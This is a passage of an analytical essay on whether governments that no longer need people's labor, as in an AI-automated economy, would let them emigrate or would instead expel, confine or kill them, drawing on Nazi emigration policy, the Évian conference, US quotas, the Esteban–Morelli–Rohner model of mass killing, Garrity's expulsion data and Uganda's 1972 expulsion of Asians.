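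These motives could weaken in a rich AI state that did not depend on foreign goodwill. Its government might stop caring what exiles said, and k would then fall toward zero. Turkmenistan gives little reason to expect this. China buys its gas regardless of what Turkmen exiles publish, but the Turkmen government still put a woman in her seventies in a hospital to keep her from a meeting in Geneva.

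## Jews under Nazi rule: from forced emigration to a ban on leaving

Turkmenistan's rulers stop some people from leaving even though they have no use for them. Germany's Nazi government, by contrast, pressed Jews to emigrate for more than eight years after it took power in January 1933. In October 1941 it forbade them to leave. By then it had begun murdering Jews on a vast scale.

The Nazis began persecuting Jews because they believed Jews were a hostile race, not because Jews' labor had lost its value. They drove out people whose work Germany could have used, including many of its leading scientists. German Jews were on the whole better trained than other Germans (Ritschl 2019, *Financial Destruction*). In the game between a citizen and a state, the government behaved as if L, the value of a citizen's staying, was negative for every Jew, whatever he or she produced. The case therefore bears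 on step 3 of the hopeful reply, that rulers let unwanted people go on bearable terms, and on step 4, that some other place admits them. It cannot test steps 1 and 2, which concern labor.

### Who got out, and when

About 523,000 Jews lived in Germany in January 1933, less than 1 percent of the population, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Jewish Refugees, 1933–1939*. Some 37,000 left that year, after the Nazis organized a boycott of Jewish shops and the government dismissed Jews from the civil service. Many went only as far as France, Belgium or the Netherlands. Departures then declined and hardly rose after the Nuremberg Laws of 1935 deprived Jews of civil rights. Many Jews expected the government to fall soon, and other countries were already reluctant to admit them.

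The government used much more force in 1938. On the night of 9 November, later known as Kristallnacht, Nazi mobs attacked hundreds of synagogues and thousands of businesses, and police arrested thousands of Jewish men. According to *The Refugee's Dilemma*, by Buggle, Mayer and colleagues, many prisoners could get out only by agreeing to sell their belongings and emigrate within a few months. About 150,000 Jews had left Germany by 1938, and the total reached 282,000 by September 1939.

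Emigration from Austria was faster still. Germany annexed the country in March 1938, when about 185,000 Jews lived there. That August Adolf Eichmann, an SS officer, opened an office in Vienna where applicants went from desk to desk, gave up their property, and came out with a passport and a deadline for leaving. The office made richer Jews pay for poorer ones to emigrate. In January 1939 the German government adopted the Vienna method for the whole country. By September 1939, eighteen months after the annexation, some 117,000 Jews, or 63 percent, had left Austria, while Germany had taken more than six years to drive out 54 percent of its Jews.

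The war cut off most emigration routes. At the end of 1939, about 202,000 Jews still lived in Germany and another 57,000 in Austria, many of them old. By October 1941, 163,000 were left in Germany. GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents, records that Nazi officials deported 6,500 Jews from southwestern Germany to France in October 1940. The drop of 39,000 includes these deportees as well as deaths, so fewer than 33,000 people can have emigrated in those 22 months. The Nazis murdered the vast majority of those who remained.

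Nearly 100,000 emigrants had gone to countries that Germany later conquered. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Refugees* says the Germans then deported and killed the vast majority of them. That share looks too high, since Buggle and colleagues find that the Germans deported 54 percent of the refugees who had gone to the Netherlands and 36 percent of those in Belgium. Even so, people who had left early, lost most of their property and settled abroad were often no safer than if they had stayed at home.

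### What emigrants had to give up

In 1931, before the Nazis came to power, Germany introduced a 25 percent flight tax on large fortunes leaving the country during a financial crisis. The Nazis lowered the threshold from 200,000 marks to 50,000, so the tax also hit the middle class. It had raised less than a million marks before 1933. According to the German education website Lernen aus der Geschichte, it brought in 342 million in 1938, and 90 percent of the revenue came from people fleeing religious or racial persecution.

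Emigrants lost even more to the currency controls. After paying the tax, they had to leave the rest of their money in a blocked German account and could change only part of it into foreign currency. Ritschl uses central bank records to estimate what share they could change, and the table applies his estimates to a family with 100,000 marks.

| Year | Share the emigrant could convert after tax | Amount that got out | Loss |
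|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 80% | 60,000 | 40% |
| 1935 | 35% | 26,250 | 74% |
| 1936 | 19% | 14,250 | 86% |
| 1937 | 10% | 7,500 | 92.5% |

The central bank's records also cover Germany's payments on its foreign debts, and officials probably gave Jews a worse rate than other claimants. Ritschl quotes the historian Frank Bajohr's figure of 65 percent for losses in 1934, so the first row may understate the losses. From 1933 to 1937, emigrants who paid the tax lost about 77 percent overall.

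One route was much cheaper. In August 1933 the economics ministry reached a transfer agreement, usually known by its Hebrew name Haavara, with Zionist organizations that wanted Jews to settle in Palestine. An emigrant paid marks into an account in Germany, and a trading company used them to buy German goods and sell them in Palestine. The emigrant then received much of the proceeds in local currency, which mattered because Britain, which governed Palestine, admitted people with £1,000 outside its quotas for workers. Emigrants moved somewhat over 100 million marks this way before the war, and about 60,000 people reached Palestine, though many of them had too little money to use the scheme. Germany gained exports and weakened a foreign boycott of its goods, so it had a reason to offer better terms on this route than on others.

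The flight tax and the blocked accounts gave Jewish families with savings a reason to stay, because Jews who remained paid no comparable tax before 1938. That changed after Kristallnacht, when the government imposed a levy on all Jews with more than 5,000 marks, first of 20 percent and later of 25, which eventually raised more than 1.1 billion marks. After that, families lost savings whether they stayed or left. A news report of the time, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Nazi Restrictions, Special Taxes Strip Jews of Wealth*, described emigrants who could carry ten marks in cash and had to sell the rest to a state bank at 6.5 percent of its value. A family with 100,000 marks that paid both the flight tax and the levy would have had 55,000 left, worth about 3,600 abroad. In late 1938 officials cut the supply of foreign currency for emigrants to almost nothing. Ritschl thinks this trapped many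 people trying to leave at the last minute.

In the game, a state that wants a citizen gone would pay up to 0.5 to be rid of her. Germany instead took nearly everything its emigrants owned, partly because the SS wanted Jews out of the country while the economics ministry and the central bank wanted foreign currency. These aims conflicted because other countries were more willing to admit people with money. Mannering's thesis on the refugee crisis finds that by 1938 many of the Jews still in Germany were too poor or too old to be good candidates for settlement elsewhere. The German government had caused much of that poverty.

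### What the delegates offered at Évian

In July 1938 delegates from 32 countries met at Évian, a French resort on Lake Geneva, to discuss refugees from Germany and Austria. US President Franklin Roosevelt had called the conference, but he made clear in his invitation that no country would have to change its immigration rules, as Yad Vashem's *Evian Conference* notes. Representatives of Jewish and other relief organizations got only short hearings, and many delegates avoided naming Germany.

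The United States offered to fill its existing quota of 27,370 immigrants a year from Germany and Austria. Most other offers were smaller or came with conditions. Chile, Ecuador, Venezuela and Colombia would take only farm workers, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *8 Latin American Countries Pledge Aid to Refugees at Evian Parley*. Mexico would admit refugees in proportion to what others did. Denmark wanted to exclude refugees from eastern Europe. The Australian delegate, whose speech 70 Voices reproduces, said that "we have no real racial problem" and did not want to import one. Only the Dominican Republic agreed to take a substantial number of additional refugees, but fewer than a thousand Jews settled there.

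The preference for farm workers excluded most German Jews, who lived in cities and were often merchants or professionals. Jewish organizations in Germany trained young people in farming and crafts to make them more acceptable. Some qualifications, such as a lawyer's training in German civil law, were worth little abroad. The Highland and Island Emigration Society had likewise chosen emigrants for skills that Australia could use. In 1938 countries judged refugees by their labor, even though Germany was persecuting them for other reasons. If labor were worth nothing anywhere, those offers of entry would not exist.

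The conference set up an intergovernmental committee with little authority and almost no money. Its closing meeting recommended that emigrants be able to take their property, which would have made them easier to place, but Germany did not agree. A German newspaper jeered at the conference under the headline "No One Wants To Have Them" (Jewish Virtual Library, *German Paper Ridicules Evian Conference*). The German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, complained that everyone in his government wanted to get rid of the Jews but "no country wishes to receive them".

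### American quotas

A 1924 law capped immigration to the United States by country of birth, at about 26,000 people a year from Germany, and made no separate provision for refugees. Consuls also had to refuse anyone likely to become a "public charge", meaning dependent on public support. In practice most applicants needed an American sponsor with enough money to guarantee their living costs, and for many this was the hardest requirement to meet. Germany made it harder by taking emigrants' savings, so that people who could have supported themselves had to find someone else to do it.

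The United States did not fill the quota in any year from 1933 to 1938. In fiscal year 1936 it issued 6,978 visas, 27 percent of the quota. Unused places did not carry over to the next year, so about 19,000 lapsed. The State Department enforced the rules strictly, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Limits on Jewish Refugees from Germany*, the Nazis often denied applicants the documents that American officials demanded.

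The United States filled the quota in 1939, but by then it was far too small. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Immigration to the United States 1933–41* counts 309,782 people on the waiting list that June, enough to fill the quota for more than eleven years. In the same fiscal year, 94,921 visas under other countries' quotas, most of them from the British quota, went unused because the law did not allow officials to transfer them.

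Roosevelt allowed about 12,000 Germans already in the country on visitors' visas to stay, but he did not ask Congress to raise the quota. In a poll two weeks after Kristallnacht, 72 percent of Americans opposed admitting more Jewish exiles. A bill to admit 20,000 refugee children outside the quota never came to a vote. Its opponents argued that the children would take resources, and eventually jobs, from American children.

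The United States still took more refugees from Nazism than any other country, between 180,000 and 225,000 from 1933 to 1945. Nearly 111,000 Jewish refugees landed in New York on more than 1,200 ships between March 1938 and October 1941, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The United States and the Refugee Crisis, 1938–41*.

### A ship sent back, a program for children and an open port

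The German liner *St. Louis* left Hamburg for Havana on 13 May 1939 with 937 passengers, most of them Jews. Many were on the waiting list for American visas and meant to stay in Cuba until their turn came. In Havana they learned that the landing certificates they had bought were invalid, and the Cuban government ordered the ship out. It sailed toward Miami, but the American immigration quota for the year was already full. Roosevelt made no exception, and on 6 June the ship turned back toward Europe.

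A Jewish relief organization persuaded Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands to share the passengers while the ship was still at sea. Their survival depended heavily on which country took them, though in June 1939 any of the four would have looked like an escape. Britain took 287, and nearly all of them survived the war. The other three countries took 620, and Germany invaded all three in May 1940. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum has traced 254 deaths among those 620, or 41 percent. About 46 percent of those in the Netherlands died, as did just under 40 percent of those in Belgium and France.

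Britain also admitted about 10,000 children in 1938 and 1939 through an emergency program known as the Kindertransport. Private sponsors had to guarantee the children's upkeep. The parents could not come, and many did not survive. Adults found it harder to enter, because an employer had to prove that no British person could do the job. Many who got in worked as domestic servants, one of the few kinds of work open to them.

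More than 18,000 Jews from Germany and the countries it had annexed went to Shanghai, where they could land without a visa. The city did not invite them or need their labor, but it satisfied step 4 better than most democracies did because no single authority controlled who arrived. Several foreign powers governed parts of the city, and Japan had occupied the area around it in 1937. The journey was long and expensive, and the authorities began to require permits in August 1939, though some people still got in until 1941. Japan confined most of the refugees to a crowded district in 1943, and many died of disease, but the great majority survived.

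### The ban on leaving

The German government first banned Jewish emigration in occupied Poland. A decree of 25 October 1940, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Ban on Jewish Emigration From The Government-General*, gave two reasons. The first was that places abroad were already scarce, and every Polish Jew who got one left fewer for Jews from Germany, Austria and the Czech lands, whom the government was more anxious to remove. The second was that Polish Jews supplied many of the world's rabbis and religious teachers, so letting them go would strengthen Jewish life elsewhere. This second reason resembles the Turkmen government's fear of what its critics might do abroad, but the German government applied it to a whole people.

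Other governments' restrictions had nearly ended emigration from Germany before the German ban. In June 1941 the United States began refusing visas to people with close relatives in Nazi territory, because it feared that Germany would use those relatives to force refugees to spy. In July American consulates in German-held territory closed, after which it was almost impossible to get out.

On 23 October 1941 the head of the SS, Heinrich Himmler, banned Jewish emigration with immediate effect. His order, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Order Banning the Emigration of Jews from the Reich*, allowed exceptions only in rare cases where the state had a genuine interest in someone's departure. "Evacuation", which meant deportation to the east, would continue. Deportation trains had been running for a week, and by 4 November twenty of them had taken 20,000 Jews from Vienna, Prague, Berlin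 and other cities to the ghetto in Łódź, as Hilberg's *The Destruction of the European Jews* records. In late November the government issued a decree stripping Jews outside Germany, including those it was deporting, of their citizenship and all remaining property.

### Why expulsion gave way to murder

Most historians now describe the genocide as the result of a series of decisions. Some once thought that Hitler had intended to kill the Jews from the beginning. That is hard to reconcile with a policy that helped push out several hundred thousand people in the 1930s, although defenders of the view reply that he was waiting for a war to give him cover.

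In an influential account, *The Origins of the Final Solution* (2004), Christopher Browning writes that Nazi leaders spent 1939 to 1941 looking for somewhere to send the Jews under their control, first a reservation near Lublin in Poland, then the French island of Madagascar, and then conquered Soviet land. The Madagascar plan depended on sea routes that Britain still controlled, and the others failed or stalled too. Meanwhile, each conquest brought more Jews under German rule. SS and police units began shooting Soviet Jews after the invasion in June 1941, and Browning thinks the leadership extended the killing to all of Europe's Jews between July and October, while elated by its victories. Christian Gerlach dates Hitler's decision to December 1941, after the United States entered the war. On either dating, the government banned emigration during the months when it was moving from expulsion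 to killing.

The theft from Jews was thorough, but the amounts were too small to be the reason for the murders. Ritschl finds that Jews owned about 0.75 percent of Germany's real capital in the 1930s, almost exactly their share of the population. The historian Götz Aly gives greed more weight, arguing that ordinary Germans' gains from stolen property and plunder helped to drive the genocide.

The value of Jews' labor did not protect them either. In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic region, asked Berlin whether he should have all Jews killed regardless of economic interests, such as the army's need for skilled workers. The ministry replied that economic considerations should not count, according to Yad Vashem's *Exchange Of Letters Between Reichskommissar Lohse and the Ministry*. Other officials wanted the labor. In December 1942 Himmler ordered that at least 35,000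 people fit for work go to concentration camps by the end of January, according to a Nuremberg trial transcript on the French website PHDN. Work postponed death for some prisoners, and a minority survived the war, but the government was killing people whose work it needed during a desperate labor shortage.

Rulers who merely found a population useless would lack the hatred that drove the Nazis, and they might well tolerate those people, as the landlords of Coigach tolerated their tenants. But the Nazi case shows that rulers can stop letting people leave while still wanting to be rid of them. The German government counted on other countries to take the Jews, and when it ran out of places to send them, it did not go back to letting them live in Germany.

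### How much closed doors mattered

Buggle and colleagues tried to measure how many more Jews would have left Germany if other countries had behaved differently. From a list of Jewish residents that the German Federal Archives compiled from more than a thousand sources, they took 167,108 adults whose date of emigration or deportation was known. They estimated how each person's chance of leaving depended on the attractions of the possible destinations and on what had happened to the person's acquaintances, whom they took to be people of similar age from the same birthplace. They counted only acquaintances in other German cities, so that shared local conditions would not distort the result. People were more likely to leave when more of these acquaintances had left or spent time in custody.

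They changed one condition at a time in this model from 1936 onward and calculated the outcome by 1941. The ranges come from two ways of estimating the model.

| Change from 1936 | More emigrants | Fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The US admits 5,000 more Jews that year | 8.5–13.6% | 5.1–7.8% |
| Palestine stays as open as in 1935 | 7.3–10.5% | 4.4–6.1% |
| All destinations let refugees work freely | 12.2–20.3% | 5.9–10.2% |
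| Fares to all overseas ports fall by half | 9.7–13.8% | 5.7–8.0% |
| Jews know in 1936 how common detention will become after Kristallnacht | 2.6–4.3% | 1.3–2.2% |

Buggle and colleagues conclude that barriers abroad kept more people in Germany than misjudgment of the danger did. They acknowledge that the last row is not a full test of this, because it concerns only detention. If Jews had known in 1936 that the government would try to kill them all, far more would have tried to leave. The percentages are also rough, because the list overrepresents people who stayed and has no information on wealth.

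The change in the first row would not have required a new law, because the United States left about 19,000 places in its German quota unused in 1936, nearly four times the 5,000 in the model. Earlier openings also had a multiplying effect, because people who left encouraged others to follow. Without that effect, the 5,000 extra American places would have raised total emigration by 4 percent instead of 8.5 percent.

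In the lower estimates, the American measure would have saved 95 lives for every 100 additional emigrants. Freedom to work would have saved only 76, because some refugees would have taken jobs in countries that Germany later occupied, such as the Netherlands.

These estimates cover only Jews living in Germany. Most of the roughly six million victims lived in Poland and the Soviet Union and came under German rule after the war had closed most borders. The Nazi government allowed German Jews to leave for more than eight years, but it allowed Polish Jews to leave for about thirteen months, when they had almost nowhere to go.

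## Expulsion, confinement or killing: a formal model and the record since 1900

Hatred drove the Nazi government to murder people it had first tried to expel. Rulers without that hatred may still be better off with fewer people in the country. They can let unwanted people leave, the only possibility the hopeful reply covers, but they can also expel, confine or kill them. An economic model describes when a ruling group gains by shrinking the rest of the population, and two datasets record how often governments since about 1900 have expelled or confined whole groups.

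### A budget that rulers have to share

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2010) models a country with two groups, one of which holds power. Everyone produces the same amount, so output is proportional to population. The government taxes part of this output and also has income that needs little labor, such as oil money. The group in power decides how to divide all of this revenue between the two groups.

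The rulers owe the excluded group a minimum share of the revenue, which grows with the group's share of the population. If the group is 40 percent of the population and is entitled to half its population share, it gets 20 percent of the revenue. Esteban and colleagues think rulers pay this much partly because a large group could rebel and partly because foreign governments can make aid or trade depend on fair treatment.

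The model has three stages. First, the excluded group decides whether to rebel, at a fixed cost. If it rebels, each side chooses how much to spend on fighting, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Finally, whoever holds power pays the other group the minimum and decides how many of its members to remove. Rulers who face no rebellion also decide how many to remove.

Let A be the number of rulers, B the number of excluded people and m the number whom the rulers remove. Each person produces p, the tax rate is t, resource income is R, and f is the fraction of their population share that the excluded receive. Then

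rulers' income = (1 − t) × p × A + [1 − f × (B − m) / (A + B − m)] × [t × p × (A + B − m) + R]

The first term is what the rulers keep of their own output after tax. The first bracket is their share of government revenue, which rises with m because fewer people have a claim on it. The second bracket is total revenue, which falls as m rises because fewer people pay tax. The rulers gain from removal when the increase in their share outweighs the loss in revenue.

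### A simplified example

Suppose that rulers number 60 and the excluded 40, resource income is 100, the excluded receive half their population share, and the government takes all output in tax. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Esteban and colleagues.

| Each person produces | Rulers' income if they remove nobody | If they remove 20 | If they remove all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 157.5 | 160 |
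| 0.8 | 144 | 143.5 | 148 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 122.5 | 130 |
| 0 | 80 | 87.5 | 100 |

If each person produces 1, revenue is 200 and the rulers keep 80 percent of it, or 160. Removing 20 of the excluded people cuts revenue to 180. The remaining 20 are then a quarter of the population and get 12.5 percent of revenue, so the rulers' income falls to 157.5. If nobody produces anything, revenue is 100 with or without the removal, and removing 20 people raises the rulers' income from 80 to 87.5.

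When each person produces 0.8, removing 20 people leaves the rulers 0.5 worse off, removing 25 breaks even, and removing all 40 leaves them 4 better off. In the model, each further removal is always worth more than the one before, so rulers remove either nobody or as many as they can. Esteban and colleagues assume that foreign governments would step in if removals exceeded a certain number. In this row of the table, a limit of 24 would protect everyone, while a limit of 30 would lead the rulers to remove 30.

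Rulers who owe the excluded nothing gain nothing by removing them. They get 100 either way if the excluded produce nothing, and they lose 20 by removing 20 people who each produce 1. If the rulers owe the excluded a full equal share and nobody produces anything, removing everyone else raises the rulers' income from 60 to 100. The larger the share they owe, the more the rulers gain from removal.

Esteban and colleagues therefore predict mass killing where resource income is large, labor produces little, and outside pressure or a move toward democracy obliges rulers to share more fairly. They also expect it where the state is bad at collecting taxes, because the victims would have paid little anyway. In their model, a large ruling group has more reason to kill than a small one. Pressing a bad government to treat a minority fairly can reduce fighting but make massacre more likely, so Esteban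 and colleagues advise foreign powers to first make a credible threat to intervene against killing.

The model uses a single number, m, for people who vanish from the population, whether the rulers kill them or drive them out. Esteban and colleagues say m is meant to be the sum of the two, and they leave the choice between killing and expulsion to later research. The model can therefore show when rulers want people gone, but not whether those people survive, which the hopeful reply most depends on. The equations also leave out two considerations. Rulers might prefer killing because an expelled group can come back and claim its share again, or they might prefer expulsion because soldiers are readier to carry it out.

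### Tests of the model

Between 1960 and 2000, governments or rebels committed mass killings in 50 of 152 civil wars and in none of 23 wars between states. Esteban and colleagues attribute the difference to the budget that groups within a country share. A foreign population has no claim on the victor's revenue, so killing its members doesn't increase the victor's share. Other explanations are possible, such as that fighters are harder to tell from civilians in a civil war.

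To test the part about resources, they compared countries from 1960 to 2007, using about 2,600 to 3,200 yearly observations. Mass killings were more likely where oil production was larger relative to the economy. The main estimate was 3.6 times its standard error, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The result held when they used oil reserves instead of production, and when they looked only at years when killings began. But the world had only about fifty episodes of mass killing after 1945, so a few oil states may account for much of the pattern. Esteban and colleagues also could not rule out that other lasting differences between countries explain it, because some of their own explanatory factors, such as ethnic polarization, do not change over time.

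They ran the same analysis on the number of refugees from each country and found no clear effect of oil. If killing and displacement were really one act, oil should have affected refugee numbers. But refugee counts are a rough measure of removal, since many refugees flee fighting that nobody started in order to get rid of them. Countries that had recently become more democratic did produce more refugees, as the model predicts.

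In the closest test, Esteban and colleagues matched a database of minority groups to maps of oil and gas fields and estimated which groups suffered massacres or forced resettlement between 1996 and 2000. The table shows their estimates as approximate changes in the odds.

| Difference between groups or countries | Odds of massacre | Odds of forced resettlement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 more percentage points of the group's land lie over oil or gas | about 35% higher | about 20% higher |
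| The group is one step further behind on an economic index | about twice as high | no clear effect |
| The country scores one point higher on a 21-point democracy scale | about a third lower | no clear effect |

The second row closely fits the worry about unneeded people. Economic weakness was associated with massacre but not with resettlement, which may mean that governments more often kill poor minorities than move them. This is only weak evidence, because the data cover five years, the massacres were of suspected supporters of rebels, and a group can lag economically because its government has kept it poor. The 2015 version by Esteban, Morelli and Rohner reports the same basic findings on resources and lists low labor productivity among the conditions for mass killing.

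### Guaranteed incomes paid from AI profits

Esteban and colleagues do not discuss AI, but they intend their resource term to cover all "sources of public revenue that do not require intensive labor input", and a tax on the profits of AI companies fits that description. If machines did nearly all the work, people would add almost nothing to government revenue, and a guaranteed income would be the share that rulers owe them. The bottom row of the first table would then apply. Each person who received the income would leave less for everyone else, and losing that person would not shrink the total.

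In the game between a citizen and a state, such an income makes L negative, so rulers gain by getting rid of the people who receive it. A government that owed them nothing could ignore them. So a promise meant to protect people whose labor has lost its value could give rulers a reason to exclude them.

The strength of the reason depends on the form of the promise. Suppose that 40 of 100 people are excluded, and that resource income grows from 100 to 10,000 while nobody produces anything. If the excluded are promised half their population share of the income, the rulers pay them 20 at first and 2,000 later, always a fifth of the total. If each excluded person is promised a fixed payment of 0.5, the rulers pay 20 in both cases, which falls from 20 percent of the total to 0.2 percent. Rulers that rich would hardly notice the fixed payment and would have little reason to end it. The people who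 live on it would fall ever further behind the rulers, but they would be safer than people entitled to a percentage.

The size of the ruling group matters too. If one person rules the other 99 and owes them half their population share of total income, removing 20 of them raises the ruler's income only from 50.5 to 50.6, because the remaining 79 are together still owed nearly as much. A tiny elite gains much only by removing almost everyone. By this logic, removal is more tempting to a large group that holds power and shares with a minority. Again, this holds only if the claim is a percentage. If each person receives a fixed payment, removing a fifth of them saves a fifth of the cost.

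Strong institutions can protect such claims, as they did in Alaska, which depends heavily on oil and has no state income tax. In 1980 its legislature planned to pay residents a yearly dividend from oil savings, with a larger payment for each year a person had lived there. Newcomers would have received much less than long-term residents. The US Supreme Court struck the plan down in 1982, and Alaska has since paid all eligible residents the same amount. Nobody has had to leave because of the dividend. But elected politicians did try to shrink the claims of recent arrivals, and they were stopped by a court they could not overrule, which a national government does not have above it.

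Broader evidence supports the reply. Besley and Persson, in *The Logic of Political Violence*, followed countries over time and found that shocks to wages and foreign aid went with repression and civil war only where institutions were not "cohesive", which roughly means obliging whoever governs to share revenue with the opposition. This is compatible with Esteban and colleagues' view that an obligation to share is dangerous, because Besley and Persson keep the size of each group fixed. If rulers cannot remove anyone, having to share makes power less worth fighting for, and Esteban and colleagues agree that it reduces fighting. The obligation becomes dangerous only when rulers can change how many people they have to share with. Courts, elections and a free press protect a guaranteed income mainly by preventing rulers from doing so.

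Esteban and colleagues also expect a settled country to be peaceful, because nobody has a new reason to act if the excluded already receive what the rulers must give them. The danger comes when something changes, such as the price of oil or the pressure to share. A shift from labor to AI would raise resource income and lower output per person, and the model treats both changes as dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the institutions might also weaken once governments stopped needing people.

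### Garrity's record of mass expulsions

The political scientist Meghan Garrity has collected the best evidence on how often governments expel whole groups. *Introducing the Government-Sponsored Mass Expulsion Dataset* (Garrity 2022) documents 139 episodes between 1900 and 2020 in which governments drove more than 30 million people across a border. She used the archives of the UN refugee agency and the Red Cross, along with histories and older datasets.

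Garrity counts an expulsion only if a government had a systematic policy of removing an ethnic, racial, religious or national group, without reviewing individual cases or recognizing a right to return. According to an article by the Schar School (2024), the policy school where she teaches, she sorts policies by the perpetrators' goals. A government commits massacre to destroy a group, expels it to move it elsewhere, assimilates it by force to erase its culture, or controls it to keep it subordinate. Expulsion can therefore involve killing, since troops may murder some people to make the rest flee.

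Three episodes account for roughly half of the 30 million. In 1923 Greece and Turkey agreed to exchange about 1.5 million people, none of whom could choose to stay. After the Second World War the victorious powers authorized the removal of between nine and twelve million ethnic Germans from Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. In 1983 Nigeria expelled over two million West African migrants.

Mass expulsion did not become rare over the century. Garrity (2023), in *Why Do Mass Expulsions Still Happen?*, reports an average of 1.56 a year over the previous fifty years, so more than half of the 139 episodes happened in that period. There were 24 between 2000 and 2020. International law has prohibited mass expulsion more and more explicitly since 1948, but hardly anyone enforces the ban, and governments that have expelled people are reluctant to complain when others do. Ghana, Niger and Chad had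 all carried out expulsions before 1983, and none of them seriously criticized Nigeria's that year.

The law has changed whom governments expel. Before 1950 the victims were nearly always citizens. Garrity finds only 12 episodes since then in which governments expelled citizens alone. Governments now expel citizens together with foreigners and refugees and present the expulsions as immigration policy. This makes Kuwait's cancellation of citizenship more worrying, because people are easier to expel once they are legally foreigners.

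Democracies have also expelled people. In the 1930s and the 1950s, the United States expelled Mexicans and, with them, American citizens of Mexican descent. In a 2022 article for Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, Garrity reports that authoritarian governments carried out 37 percent of the expulsions, democracies 17 percent, and governments that mixed features of both the rest. These figures are shares of the expulsions, not rates, so they don't show how likely a democracy is to expel people compared with a dictatorship.

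### Why governments expel

In her dissertation, *Disorderly And Inhumane* (2022), Garrity finds four kinds of motive for expulsion. A government may suspect that a group will help a foreign enemy, be undoing colonial rule, want the country for those it regards as its natives, or be fighting a rebellion or taking revenge for one. The cost of supporting people is not among these motives. Garrity stresses that economic reasons have been more important than earlier research allowed, but the people expelled for economic reasons were usually a threat because they were doing well or because others thought they were taking jobs.

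Many governments with the same motive expelled nobody. To find out why, Garrity compared four pairs of governments in similar positions, where only one government in each pair carried out an expulsion. In one pair, described in the University of Pennsylvania magazine Omnia, Nigeria expelled African migrants and South Africa, under similar pressure, did not. The differences lay in what the government's allies wanted and how the group's homeland and other countries reacted. Garrity found that outsiders sometimes encouraged expulsion, as the League of Nations did after the First World War.

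Nigeria is the case in her data that comes closest to a state shedding labor it no longer needed. The migrants, about half of them Ghanaians, had come during the oil boom of the 1970s. When the oil price fell and jobs disappeared, officials sorted them by the value of their work. The government gave unskilled workers without papers about two weeks to leave, gave skilled workers longer, and exempted some professionals.

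Leaving was difficult because Ghana had closed its land border the year before to stop smuggling, and Togo, which lies on the way, shut its own for fear that the migrants would be stuck there. Large numbers waited in Benin with little food or shelter until Ghana opened its border at the end of January. Ghana's government had to be pushed into letting them in, even though they were its own citizens.

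### Uganda's Asians, 1972

On 4 August 1972 Idi Amin, Uganda's military ruler, gave the country's Asian residents 90 days to leave. Their families had come from British India, some as indentured laborers and others as traders. Colonial rules had favored them over Africans, and by independence in 1962 they dominated commerce and the skilled professions. Amin accused them of dodging taxes, cheating African traders and refusing to integrate, and many Ugandans welcomed the expulsion.

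More than 50,000 people left Uganda, and only about 1,500 remained at the deadline. Amin's order at first covered only foreigners, but he extended it to Ugandan citizens. Nearly 20,000 of those expelled were citizens, and they became stateless. Each person could take $120 and 485 pounds of belongings.

The Asians were among the people whose loss would hurt Uganda most. In the game between a citizen and a state, they had a high L, and a state that considered its future revenue would have tried to keep them. But they also owned shops, houses and factories that others could take over immediately. Amin's military allies took most of the property, poor Ugandans gained almost nothing, and the economy collapsed. Esteban and colleagues remark that their model could easily include private wealth for rulers to seize. Being productive would then protect a group less, since productive people tend to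 have more to steal.

Where the expelled could go depended on their passports and skills. Britain admitted about 27,000, more than any other country. Most of them held British passports, but a 1968 law had taken away their right to enter freely. The government's lawyers advised that a country must accept its own nationals when another country expels them, and Prime Minister Edward Heath took that view despite loud opposition. The city council of Leicester, where many had relatives, paid for a newspaper advertisement in Uganda urging people not to come.

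Canada took about 6,000. Its points system favored education and job skills, though officials relaxed the rules for this group, many of whom were well-educated professionals and shopkeepers. India accepted several thousand, some of whom held British passports and expected to move on to Britain. For those with no nationality, the United Nations arranged flights to temporary centers in Austria, Italy, Malta and other European countries while it looked for governments to take them.

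If nobody's skills had any value, Canada would lose its main reason for choosing these refugees. Britain would still have a legal duty to its own nationals, and West Germany would still have its commitment to East German pensioners.

Expulsion at least left the victims alive to return. Amin fled Uganda in 1979, and in 1986 President Yoweri Museveni invited the Asians back. Some returned, and Uganda has an Asian community again.

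### People the expulsion record leaves out

Garrity's definition covers only ethnic, racial, religious and national groups, so it excludes political groups and people whom a government removes because they are poor, old, sick or out of work. In 1980 Cuba let about 125,000 people sail from the port of Mariel to Florida, and officials put some prisoners and psychiatric patients on the boats. The Mariel episode falls outside the definition, though it is closer to what the hopeful reply describes than most of the 139 episodes are.

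The dataset of minorities that Esteban and colleagues used has the same limit. Neither dataset can show how rulers treat unneeded people from their own group, whom a shared language or religion may well protect. Both also record only what governments did to the groups they targeted. If a government stopped needing some of its people and then left them alone, as most Highland landlords did for a generation, neither dataset would count it. So the records show that many kinds of government have regularly used mass expulsion, but they give little basis for estimating how likely it is once labor loses its value.

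Garrity warns that repeated expulsions can turn into something worse, as happened to the Rohingya of Myanmar.

### 150 systems of camps

Rulers can also lock up people they do not want. *Introducing the Concentration Camps (CCamps v1.0) dataset* (Van Nostrand, Braithwaite and Solomon, 2025) lists 150 camp systems that governments and others ran between 1896 and 2018. It defines such a system as a set of enclosed places, outside the normal rules of detention, that hold civilians from a targeted population living in the territory. The people in charge neglect the inmates on purpose, often force them to work and sometimes kill them in large numbers.

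That is about 1.2 new entries in the list per year, slightly more than Garrity's average for expulsions. The comparison is loose, because one camp system may last for decades and hold millions while another is small and brief, but it does show that states choose confinement no less often than expulsion. Democracies have used both. Stone's (2017) global history of concentration camps emphasizes that liberal democracies as well as dictators have used them.

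Britain did so in South Africa. From 1900 its army burned the farms of the Boers, the Dutch-speaking settlers it was fighting, and put their families in camps so that they could not feed the guerrillas. About 28,000 Boers died in the camps, most of them children and most from disease. At least 14,000 Black Africans died in separate camps. The army's motive for holding the Boer families had nothing to do with labor, and neither does the Turkmen government's for stopping the relatives of exiles from leaving.

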